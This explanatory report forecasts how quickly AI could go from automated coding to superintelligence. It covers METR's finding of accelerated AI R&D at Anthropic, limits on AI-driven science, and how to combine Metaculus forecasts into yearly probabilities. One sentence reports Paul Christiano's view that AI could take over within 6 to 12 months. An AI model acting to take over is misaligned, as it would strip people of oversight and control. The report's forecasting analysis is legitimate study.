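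The AI Futures Project follows AI research through three stages. The first ends with an "automated coder", which can replace a company's entire coding staff. The second ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", which can also choose research directions and interpret experiments as well as the best human researcher, so the company no longer needs human researchers. In the third, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence or runs into limits. The group defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

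The key parameter in the later stages is how quickly AI acquires "research taste", the skill of picking good experiments and learning from them. Faster coding helps less and less once computing power limits the laboratory, but better taste gets more out of each experiment. If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, doublings speed up without additional computing power. Otherwise, the intelligence explosion can stall until the company obtains more.

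Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, ran the model with his own parameters in December 2025. The result was a 26% chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance in under three years. He then raised these figures to 30% and 60% to account for things the model left out. He raised the three-year figure mainly because AI would also speed up chip research, chip production and the rest of the economy, so superintelligence could still arrive within three years if software progress alone was too slow.

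Lifland's distribution is similar to Metaculus's, which gave slightly more than 25% to a gap under a year and slightly more than 50% to a gap under three years. But the two forecasts cover different intervals, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Lifland starts from an automated coder and stops at an AI with superhuman cognitive abilities, while Metaculus starts from weak AGI and also requires physical skills. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo said he didn't trust the model very much for the date of AGI, and trusted it even less for take-off speed.

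The group had earlier published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the take-off would last about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the pace to roughly 75%.

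Most forecast changes in 2026 affected when take-off would start more than how long it would last. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo also made minor changes that made his forecast take-off slightly faster. In the summer, the group began accounting for the time needed to train a new model before its improvements can be used, which made very fast take-offs less likely. METR later published evidence from inside an AI company.

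### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far on whether the feedback loop has started. METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews there between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They compared how fast the company's models had improved before and after October 2025, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

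Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made roughly two years of progress in one. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

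METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

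Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but said publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

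The data on released models doesn't settle whether progress has accelerated. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the same pace. The results from unreleased models make that much harder to argue, but only Anthropic and METR have seen them in full.

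Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. If they were right, that gain would have only about doubled the pace of progress. Excluding the acceleration that METR attributes to other causes, the pace would have risen about 1.7-fold, or only about 16% for each doubling of researchers' output. That would suggest a severe shortage of something other than labour, most likely computing power for experiments.

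The calculation is probably too pessimistic. People tend to exaggerate how much a tool helps them. The figure of 12 also describes the latest model, while the acceleration is an average over a year in which most of the work used weaker models. Employees had reported about half that gain a few months earlier. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

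In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%, which suggests that it could follow the superhuman researcher within months.

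They checked the date with several methods. Extrapolating recent gains in research taste gave a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027, and extrapolating employees' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The median was February 2027 when they kept only the simulations that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, and later when they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May. A simple model of Davidson's gave superintelligence about a year after November 2026, but it assumes that software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion, which is the main point in dispute.

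A doubled pace of progress is much slower than a take-off lasting months would require. If superintelligence is ten years of progress beyond AGI at the old rate, doubling that rate would shorten the gap to five years. Shortening it to one year would require an average pace ten times the old rate, so the acceleration would have to continue well beyond what METR measured.

### A decade or a few months?

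Many arguments for a gap of a decade or more start with limits on computing power. Astral Codex Ten expects a worldwide shortage around 2028 and thinks it could hold back progress more than expected, because better algorithms may themselves depend on large experiments. Lifland replies that a company with almost unlimited AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments, and that AI with better research taste would waste fewer of them. But in his own model, before he adjusted the results, 57% of simulations took more than three years to reach superintelligence or never reached it.

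Another argument is that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do, because they favour tasks with clear right answers and real work is messier. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. On real research work, the systems complete much shorter tasks than benchmark trends suggest. The typical length of tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations of METR's data predicted.

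METR's estimate of a doubled pace also applies only to well-specified tasks, so it doesn't resolve Naam's objection. But Naam had little or no data from Anthropic, the company where METR found the acceleration. OpenAI's systems may be speeding up research less than Anthropic's.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, doubted that automated researchers could quickly fix current AI's most basic weakness, that it can't learn from experience the way people do. He found it implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn would discover how to create that ability when human researchers had failed for decades. Kokotajlo also took this weakness seriously, but he noted that researchers had overcome one supposed limit of AI after another in the past ten years. According to Zvi, Patel was among those who revised their views after METR's report.

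How much these two objections lengthen the gap depends on the definition of AGI. If AGI must already be able to handle messy work and learn on the job, the objections are reasons to expect AGI later and don't affect the time after it. Metaculus's weak AGI requires neither ability, so the objections are reasons to expect a longer gap after it. Two people who define AGI differently could therefore agree on the date of superintelligence and still disagree by years about the gap.

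The case for a gap of months has gained support since the METR report. Paul Christiano, who once wrote a well-known argument for a slow take-off, now predicts very rapid progress and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Zvi agrees that superintelligence in 2027 is a real possibility, but he gives a superhuman AI researcher less than a 50% chance of arriving that year and worries that some people are overreacting. His caution seems justified, because the new evidence covers about a year at one company. That evidence makes a short gap more likely than it looked in 2025, but it can't show whether the acceleration will continue once AI takes over the research.

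Governments and companies could also lengthen the gap on purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for AI companies to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not. The AI Futures Project's 2027 forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Metaculus forecasters have to allow for one, so they should expect a longer gap even if they agree with the project on every technical question.

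## How quickly could very capable AI solve hard scientific problems?

The last step in the forecast is to estimate how long superintelligent AI would need to solve a hard scientific problem. Problems differ too much for a single estimate. AI might settle an open mathematical conjecture in a few hours of computing, whereas doctors have to test a treatment for Alzheimer's disease on patients whose illness develops over decades.

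### What the time consists of

The time to a usable result is the sum of the time it takes to find an idea, build equipment, run experiments, check the result, and get it approved or adopted. More intelligence shortens some of these much more than others:

| Part of the work | What smarter AI can do | What it can't easily shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the idea | Almost all of it, if existing data contains the answer | Waiting for data that nobody has collected |
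| Building equipment | Produce better designs and manage the work | Manufacturing, delivery and installation |
| Running experiments | Choose more informative ones and run many side by side | The time a cell, an animal or a patient takes to respond |
| Checking | Write proofs a computer can verify, reanalyse old data | Repeating a measurement in the real world |
| Approval and adoption | Prepare the paperwork and find treatments that work better | Legal requirements and people's willingness to change |

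Researchers usually go through several rounds of this, because a failed experiment sends them back for a new idea. If a project needs *n* rounds, the research time is roughly

*n* × (thinking time + experiment time).

A hypothetical project that needs eight rounds, each with two months of thinking and three months of experiments, would take 40 months. An AI that thinks instantly would cut this to 24 months. To finish sooner, it would have to need fewer rounds, perhaps by choosing experiments that each rule out more possibilities. If three rounds were enough, the project would take nine months. Much of the disagreement between optimists and sceptics is about how few rounds an AI would need.

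Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, use a simpler formula:

total time = compressible time ÷ speed-up + non-compressible time.

Their example is a three-year project with 24 months of desk work and 12 months in the laboratory. For three of the laboratory months, the researchers can only wait for biological processes such as cell growth. Suppose that advanced AI does the desk work 100 times as fast and the other laboratory work 25 times as fast. The project then takes

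24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 3.6 months.

The project is now ten times as fast, but waiting takes up 83% of it, up from about 8%. Even with infinitely fast AI, the project would still take the three months of waiting. If only the desk work speeds up, the project takes about a year.

The factors of 100 and 25 come from the upper range of published results, many of which cover a single task under favourable conditions. One automated chemistry system ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times as fast as doing them by hand, partly because it handled 16 samples at once. Running samples in parallel doesn't help when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

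Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight senior biomedical researchers whether such factors would apply to projects they had led, which had lasted six years on average. Seven of the eight thought the factors were too high for running experiments, and seven thought they were too high for generating hypotheses. Eight people are too few to settle the question, but they knew what had taken time in their own projects.

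### A conjecture, a material and a medicine

Mathematics needs no laboratory, so AI can look for a proof, write it and check it entirely inside a computer, as DeBardeleben (2026) points out in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and in October 2026 released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. This average covers only the released results, and the model presumably failed on most of the problems, so it doesn't show that a particular famous conjecture would take three hours.

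The DeBardeleben paper also tracks a public table of record-breaking networks. For each combination of limits on the number of connections per point and the number of steps between any two points, the table lists the largest known network. Between January and 7 October 2026, contributors replaced 192 records, in 80 of the table's 126 categories. Older updates are incomplete and the timing doesn't prove that AI was responsible, but the pace shows how fast a field can move when both search and checking happen on computers.

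Even in mathematics, some delays remain. Many of OpenAI's manuscripts come with proofs in Lean that a computer can check, but mathematicians still have to review the rest, which may contain errors. A shortage of computing power can also slow progress. OpenAI used as many as 10,000 agents for its claimed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that formal and theoretical fields will speed up first, but cautions that they too face limits on computation and on what people will pay to solve a given problem.

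Materials research needs physical samples, though some can be made quickly. An automated platform described by Hebenstreit and colleagues cut the time for sintering, which turns powder into a solid by heating it, to ten minutes from the usual two to six hours. A laboratory with such a platform can try many recipes in a month. Finding out whether a material survives years of use may still take much longer.

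A fusion device is harder because the experiment is a large machine. Suppose the machine takes six years to build. If its results show that the designers need to build another, construction alone takes twelve years, however fast the design work is. AI could help by simulating the machine well enough to get it right the first time, or by speeding up construction. DeBardeleben expects automated laboratories to help most where samples and instruments can be standardised, and less where research depends on large facilities.

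Medicines spend most of their development time in clinical trials. According to ASPE, the planning and evaluation office of the US health department, the clinical phase lasts about 95 months on average and the non-clinical phase 31 months. If AI eliminated the non-clinical phase, the total would fall by only a quarter, from 126 months to 95. BIO, a biotechnology trade association, gives a longer average of 10.5 years from the start of Phase I to approval.

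Most drugs also fail. Phase I mainly tests safety, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III tests it on many more patients. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives the share of drugs that passed each stage between 2014 and 2023. Multiplying the shares gives the chance that a drug entering Phase I reaches the market:

47% × 28% × 55% × 92% ≈ 6.7%, or about one in fifteen.

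The last figure is for drugs whose developers have applied for approval, so regulators turn away few drugs that get that far. The biggest obstacle is Phase II, where companies often find that a drug doesn't work as they hoped. If AI chose candidates well enough to double the Phase II success rate, the overall chance of approval would double to about 13%, but the trials of successful drugs would take just as long.

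Companies could also test more drugs at once. If ten candidates each have a 6.7% chance and succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.067)¹⁰ ≈ 50%.

In practice it would be lower, because drugs for the same disease often rely on the same theory of what causes it, and if that theory is wrong, they all fail. DeBardeleben raises this problem for AI-generated research in general. Even at 50%, the answer would come only when the trials end.

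### The case for a century in a decade

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei predicted that "powerful AI" could speed up biology and medicine roughly tenfold, producing the next 50 to 100 years of progress within 5 to 10 years. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone on tasks that take weeks, and can direct laboratory equipment. It would run as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

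Amodei accepts that the physical world, a lack of data, the complexity of living things and human institutions all limit what such a system could do. His argument is that biology depends heavily on a small number of major discoveries, perhaps one a year, which together account for more than half of its progress. Many are tools, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks smarter researchers could find these tools at least ten times as fast, for several reasons:

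- The same few people often make several such discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck.
- Many could have come years earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes.
- Successful projects were often small and poorly supported, so money doesn't seem to have been the main limit.
- Most of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so AI could work on many at once.

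The CRISPR example may partly reflect hindsight. Bacteria have many odd features, and someone surveying them in 1990 would not have known which to pursue. But millions of AI researchers could pursue many of them, so the example still partly supports his case.

Amodei doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time. He argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so detecting their small benefits takes a huge study. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which had large effects, in nine months. If AI found drugs with effects that large, he thinks each might take about a year from start to finish, which would leave time for a few attempts within the decade. This argument is the weakest step in forecasting a particular cure, because it assumes that a drug with a large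 effect exists and that AI can find it.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, reaches a similar conclusion for technology as a whole by estimating the growth of research effort. Ten times the progress requires much more than ten times the effort, because discoveries get harder to find and researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. Their model includes both effects and implies that making a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade, nearly doubling every year.

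They then estimate how fast AI research effort would grow once it matches that of all human researchers. In their conservative case, developers can no longer increase the size of training runs, and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. Effort still grows about fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold over the decade, which their model converts into more than 300 years of progress. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise the growth required for a century of progress in a decade to 10,000-fold. Growth in the conservative case is still a thousand times that, so they think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

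The conclusion depends on the allowance for experiments, though, which is a guess. No amount of extra thinking can compensate for slow experiments unless it reduces the number of rounds needed or leads to a faster test.

Part of Forethought's answer is that the century of progress is an average across fields. Mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could supply enough progress even if medicine and particle physics made none. That makes the estimate more plausible but less useful for the last step of the forecast, because a century's worth of progress could occur without the particular result a forecaster has in mind.

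The two estimates also start from different levels of AI capability. Amodei's starts with a system already well beyond most definitions of AGI. Forethought's decade starts when AI matches the combined effort of human researchers, so it includes any later rise to superintelligence. Adding that decade to a forecast date for superintelligence would therefore count some of that rise twice.

### How much can thinking replace experiments?

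In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty replied to Amodei that many of biology's bottlenecks are biophysical rather than computational. Nearly every project in molecular biology requires copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, which takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. Biologists often can't tell whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in a bacterium until they try it.

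McCarty also quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory took six months to discover why a project was failing. A chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. A brilliant AI that received only the experiment's data might have had no way to detect the leak, but a robot that noticed an oily film in the dish might have found it. The example shows how much depends on sensors and robotics as well as reasoning.

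McCarty thinks the delays can be shortened. *E. coli*, the bacterium that laboratories use to copy DNA, divides every 20 minutes, but a salt-marsh bacterium divides every 9.4 minutes. Switching to faster organisms, or copying DNA without using organisms at all, could save a day or two per experiment. AI could help find such improvements, but they provide much less than a tenfold speedup.

Biologists also hope to replace many experiments with a "virtual cell", a computer model that behaves like a real cell. McCarty argues that they first need far better measurements of real cells. Existing records are a poor substitute because, as *Scaling Science* (2026) describes, scientists publish selectively, which gives AI limited information about when experiments succeed or fail. An AI trained on papers may propose an experiment that several laboratories have already tried without success and never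 reported.

The opposing view is that a sufficiently intelligent system would need fewer experiments. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from the companion site to the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists ways to manage this. AI could find the answer in old data, replace a slow test with a quick one, run many unreliable tests instead of one reliable one, or build a device that works whichever theory is right.

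One of its examples is general relativity, which astronomers did not test on new data until the solar eclipse of 1919, more than three years after Einstein presented the theory. Careful thinkers didn't need to wait for that test, because the theory explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had already recorded. But this reasoning depended on having the right observations. In particle physics, as Amodei himself notes, researchers have plenty of theories and too little data to choose between them, and superintelligence might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

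Planners expected the Human Genome Project, another of the site's examples, to take fifteen years, and it finished two years early. That saving of only 13% is weak evidence for a tenfold speed-up. The project's change of pace is more relevant. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, after their methods and equipment had improved. A project can speed up a great deal once people have fixed its slowest step, but in this case that took years.

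Institutions also cause delays. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite averages of between 50 and 138 days for ethics approval and 199 days from a preprint to publication. In one study, peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spent only about six hours on each round. Journals could eliminate the waiting if they wanted to. About half of the eight researchers found very large speed-ups plausible for ethics approval and for preparing manuscripts, but all eight thought the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools would be at least a moderate limit. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) identifies long-standing habits as obstacles, such as undervaluing the people who organise data, and better models won't change these habits by themselves.

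DeBardeleben agrees that capable AI would also be better at checking results and deciding what to study. But he argues that it still couldn't use measurements nobody has made, and that an institution would still have to take responsibility for decisions such as approving a risky experiment. That seems right for medicine and large facilities. These limits hardly apply to mathematical proofs, so people who doubt that AI will quickly find cures have little reason to expect AI-driven mathematics to be slow.

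### What forecasters expect five years after AGI

In July 2024, Metaculus opened a series of 33 questions, *Five Years After AGI*, about what the world will look like by then. Unless a question says otherwise, forecasters assume that AGI has not caused human extinction. Several of the questions concern scientific results or their effects:

| Five years after AGI | Forecast (quartiles) | Forecasters | Date |
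|---|---|---|---|
| Radical life extension is widely available | 35% | 49 | January 2025 |
| Radical life extension is widely available | 65% | 88 | 7 November 2025 |
| Human mind uploading has happened | 4.5% | 85 | 26 October 2026 |
| Yearly deaths from infectious disease, per 100,000 people | 70.7 (40.9 and 103) | 14 | 26 October 2026 |
| People living in extreme poverty | 6.47% (3.19% and 8.26%) | 35 | 26 October 2026 |
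| US employment-to-population ratio | 39.7% (17.7% and 55.6%) | 28 | 26 October 2026 |

The forecast for radical life extension almost doubled in ten months, but the number of forecasters nearly doubled too, so newcomers may have caused much of the change. The new forecast is surprisingly high given how long trials take. On 26 October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was 28.1 months between weak AGI and superintelligence, based on 357 forecasters. If the five years start at weak AGI, superintelligent AI would have less than three years to find a treatment, test it and make it widely available.

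A treatment could still meet that deadline if it was already in trials when AGI arrived, or if researchers found a reliable biomarker of ageing, a measurement that shows within months whether a treatment is working. Amodei thinks such a biomarker may be the most important thing ageing research needs. Without either, 65% looks too high unless people interpret "radical" or "widely available" generously.

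The forecast for infectious disease is much less optimistic, at 70.7 deaths per 100,000 people. That would mean about 6.2 million deaths a year if the world population is then 8.79 billion, the median Metaculus forecast. Amodei expects reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease within his 5 to 10 years. Both forecasts could be right if the treatments exist but haven't reached most of the people who need them, or if they arrive after year five. The death rate forecast deserves little weight in any case, because it comes from only 14 forecasters. Forecasters and Amodei roughly agree on mind uploading, which he also expects to take more than 5 to 10 years.

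### Why growth comes later

If transformative AI is defined by economic growth, a discovery counts only once people use it widely enough to raise growth. For example, a company must build factories for a new material, and customers must redesign their products to use it. Amodei lists nuclear power and supersonic flight among technologies that worked but had much less impact than they could have, because of regulation or misplaced fears. He thinks medicine is an exception, since people generally use new drugs once regulators approve them.

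Economic growth also takes time to speed up. World growth of about 3% a year would have to increase fivefold to reach 15%, the threshold in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. That takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 doublings of the growth rate. Reaching 15% would take almost five years if the rate doubled every two years, and almost twelve if it doubled every five.

Forethought expects growth to become very rapid once robots can build factories and more robots without human labour. Humans would have to help build the first of those robots, so growth would increase fairly gradually at first. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* reports that many economic models produce growth of 20% a year or more when machines can do every task. Those tasks include physical work, which superintelligent software can't do until somebody has built the machines to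 do it.

However, growth could accelerate before scientific breakthroughs arrive. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI argue that by the time AI can fully replace researchers, it will also be able to do most other jobs, and that doing those jobs will be worth more. According to *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, part of their evidence is that research and development has contributed only about 20% of past growth in labour productivity. If they are right, the economy could pass the 15% threshold while the cure for a particular disease is still in trials.

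Even Barnett and Erdil disagree about when AI will drive substantial growth. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, a second-hand account that predates the events of 2026, reports that Barnett expects this within 10 to 15 years and Erdil in 30 to 35 years or more. They disagree mainly about how hard it will be to give AI the ability to act independently over long periods, which means that much of the 20-year difference comes from when they expect AGI rather than the delay after it.

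## How do the separate estimates combine into a probability for one year?

Forecasters can combine the three estimates by multiplying probabilities or by adding waiting times. For a given year, they need to add waiting times, because this gives the chance that the last step happens by a certain date, while multiplying gives only the chance that every step in the series happens.

### Multiplying steps and adding waits

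Suppose A, B and C are steps that either happen or don't. The chance that all three happen is

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A,B).

The last term is the chance of C given that both A and B have happened. The one-in-fifteen chance that a new drug reaches the market is also a product of conditional probabilities, because each stage's success rate covers only the drugs that passed the earlier stages. The result doesn't depend on time, so a drug that takes twenty years to reach the market counts as a success just as much as one that takes five.

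The formula is exact even when the steps influence each other, as long as each probability is conditional on the steps before it. Replacing P(B|A) with P(B) is correct only if A does not change the probability of B.

A step can include its own deadline, such as "superintelligence within two years of AGI". Multiplying the steps' probabilities then gives the chance of meeting every deadline. This leaves out futures in which one step misses its deadline but another is quick enough to make up the delay.

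To include those futures, let T1 be the wait until AGI, T2 the wait from AGI to superintelligence, and T3 the wait from superintelligence to the solution of some scientific problem. The chance of a solution within *t* years is

P(T1 + T2 + T3 ≤ t).

With two waits, this amounts to multiplying once for every possible AGI date and adding up the results:

P(T1 + T2 ≤ t) = the sum, over every *s*, of P(T1 = s) × P(T2 ≤ t − s | T1 = s).

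If AGI takes *s* years, superintelligence has *t − s* years left to arrive. The formula weights the chance that it arrives in that time by the chance that AGI takes *s* years. Adding a third wait repeats the calculation, with the total of the first two in place of T1.

### Three steps of two years each

Suppose three steps each have a median wait of two years, and the waits are independent of each other. Suppose each wait is also *exponential*, meaning the step has the same chance of happening each month until it happens. The chance that a step is still unfinished is then 50% after two years, 25% after four and 12.5% after six.

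The medians add up to six years, but the chance of finishing all three steps within six years is only 34%. For three waits of this kind, the formula is

P(T1 + T2 + T3 ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2), where x = t × ln 2 ÷ 2.

At six years, x is about 2.079 and e^(−x) is exactly 1/8, so the chance is

1 − (1 + 2.079 + 2.162)/8 ≈ 34%.

Each term inside the brackets, divided by eight, is the chance of having completed a particular number of steps after six years. The chance is 12.5% for no steps, 26% for exactly one and 27% for exactly two. The remaining 34% is the chance that all three are done.

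The chance is below 50% because a step can finish at most two years before its median but ten or twenty years after it. The average wait per step is therefore about 2.9 years, and the average total is 8.7 years. The chance of finishing reaches 50% only after 7.7 years.

Multiplying three halves gives 12.5%, which is the chance that *every* step takes two years or less. A project with waits of three years, one year and eighteen months fails that test but still finishes within six years. Such cases account for the other 22 percentage points. (The chance of having completed no steps after six years is also 12.5%, but only because both figures happen to be a half cubed.)

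Now suppose the waits rise and fall together perfectly, so that if the first takes three years, the other two do too. The total is then three times the first wait, so it is six years or less exactly when the first wait is two years or less, which has a 50% chance. In this case, adding the medians does give the median of the total.

That doesn't mean linked waits always improve the odds:

| Chance of finishing all three steps within | 3 years | 6 years | 15 years |
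|---|---|---|---|
| Waits independent | 9% | 34% | 89% |
| Waits rise and fall together | 29% | 50% | 82% |

When the three waits are independent, a quicker step often offsets a slow one, so the total is less extreme. When they move together, all three are more likely to be fast or slow at once, which makes a very early finish much more likely and a very late one more likely too.

### Superintelligence by 2030, 2035 and 2040

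The same method works with published forecasts. On 26 October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for weak AGI was 3 September 2027, with quartiles of 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. The median forecast for the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence was 28.1 months, with quartiles of 8.45 and 117 months.

The median and quartiles split each forecast into four parts, each with a 25% chance. Taking one value from the middle of each part turns the forecast into something like a four-sided die. For weak AGI, March 2027 and October 2028 are halfway between the neighbouring dates. The first and last parts have no published outer limit, so July 2026 and January 2034 are judgements. (A date in the past is possible because the question can resolve retroactively.)

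The gaps range from days to decades, so it makes more sense to find the middle of each part by ratio. The middle between the median and the upper quartile is 57 months, which is about twice the median and half the upper quartile. The middle between the lower quartile and the median, found the same way, is 15 months. For the longest 25% of gaps, 600 months is close to the middle, because the July 2025 forecast on casens's question gave a 12.1% chance to gaps longer than that. The value for the shortest part, four months, is again a judgement.

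Adding each gap to each AGI date gives sixteen dates for superintelligence. If the length of the gap doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, they are all equally likely:

| Weak AGI arrives | Gap of 4 months | Gap of 15 months | Gap of 57 months | Gap of 600 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | November 2026 | October 2027 | April 2031 | 2076 |
| March 2027 | July 2027 | June 2028 | December 2031 | 2077 |
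| October 2028 | February 2029 | January 2030 | July 2033 | 2078 |
| January 2034 | May 2034 | April 2035 | October 2038 | 2084 |

Six of the sixteen dates fall by the end of 2030, so the chance of superintelligence by then is about 38%. Eleven fall by the end of 2035, which makes the chance about 69%, and twelve fall by the end of 2040, which makes it 75%.

Counting dates in this table is the same as using the formula for two waits. For 2035, each of the first three AGI dates leaves enough time for three of the four gaps, and the last leaves enough time for two:

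¼ × ¾ + ¼ × ¾ + ¼ × ¾ + ¼ × ½ = 11/16.

The median of the sixteen dates lies between December 2031 and July 2033. Adding the two medians would instead give January 2030, which makes superintelligence look two or three years closer than the forecasts imply. Only 38% of the dates fall by the end of January 2030.

Four values only crudely approximate a whole distribution. Smooth curves through the same quartiles give roughly 43%, 63% and 71%, so the figures from the table could easily be wrong by five points. One of the sixteen dates, November 2026, has passed with no known superintelligence. Removing it changes the results to 33%, 67% and 73%.

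The judgement about late AGI dates matters more. Changing the last value from January 2034 to January 2037 lowers the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2035 from 69% to 56%. A published quartile doesn't show how the probability beyond it is spread, so anyone using only the headline figures has to guess.

The forecasts can also change a lot in a few months. On 20 June 2026, the Metaculus median for weak AGI was 23 June 2028, with quartiles of 11 November 2026 and March 2032. Using those dates with the October gap gives 31% by 2030, 56% by 2035 and 69% by 2040. Four months of changing opinions therefore added 13 points to the 2035 figure. The median had been even earlier in late October 2025, at 27 September 2027, according to the page for casens's question, so it has not moved steadily towards earlier dates.

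The probability of superintelligence by 2040 depends mostly on the longest gap considered between AGI and superintelligence. A gap of about 50 years is given a 25% chance, so the probability of superintelligence can't rise above 75% until the 2070s, however soon AGI arrives. Someone who considers such a gap absurd should put the probability for 2040 much higher than 75%, but someone who thinks superintelligence may never come has no reason to raise it.

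### Adding a scientific problem

No platform publishes a forecast for the third wait that fits this chain, so this example assumes a drug that stops Alzheimer's disease will reach patients two, five, eight or twenty years after superintelligence, with a 25% chance of each. Two years would require an effect large enough for a short trial to prove. Eight years is about the current average for clinical trials alone. Twenty years allows time for several promising theories to fail.

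There are now 64 combinations. Four of them produce the drug by the end of 2030, 18 by the end of 2035 and 31 by the end of 2040:

| | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | 38% | 69% | 75% |
| The drug, under the assumed third wait | 6% | 28% | 48% |

Adding the three medians gives July 2036, but only a third of the combinations produce the drug by then. The probability reaches 50% around the end of 2041, more than five years later. The error is larger than with two waits because the assumed third wait is also lopsided.

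For a mathematical conjecture, the third wait might be very short. If superintelligence always needed one month to find a proof, no date would move past a deadline, and the chances would stay at 38%, 69% and 75%. These figures assume that a proof must wait for superintelligence, which is a poor assumption in mathematics.

### If AGI has to do more

Metaculus's stricter AGI question gives later dates. Its October 2026 median was 8 November 2030, with quartiles of 26 March 2028 and October 2036. The same method converts this forecast into four dates: June 2027, July 2029, October 2033 and January 2045, with the first and last again set by judgement. Adding the published gap to these dates gives a 25% chance of superintelligence by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 56% by 2040.

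These figures are too low because the published gap starts at weak AGI, so the calculation counts some progress twice. A stricter definition of AGI lengthens T1, the time until AGI, but it shouldn't change the date of superintelligence, so T2, the time from AGI to superintelligence, has to get shorter.

Nobody publishes an estimate of the shorter gap, but the stricter question still sets a ceiling on the probability of superintelligence. A superintelligence that meets casens's criteria could do nearly everything the stricter question requires, so it is very unlikely to arrive before the AGI that question describes. A straight line between the stricter question's median and upper quartile gives that AGI about a 72% chance of arriving by the end of 2035, so superintelligence should have a lower chance by then.

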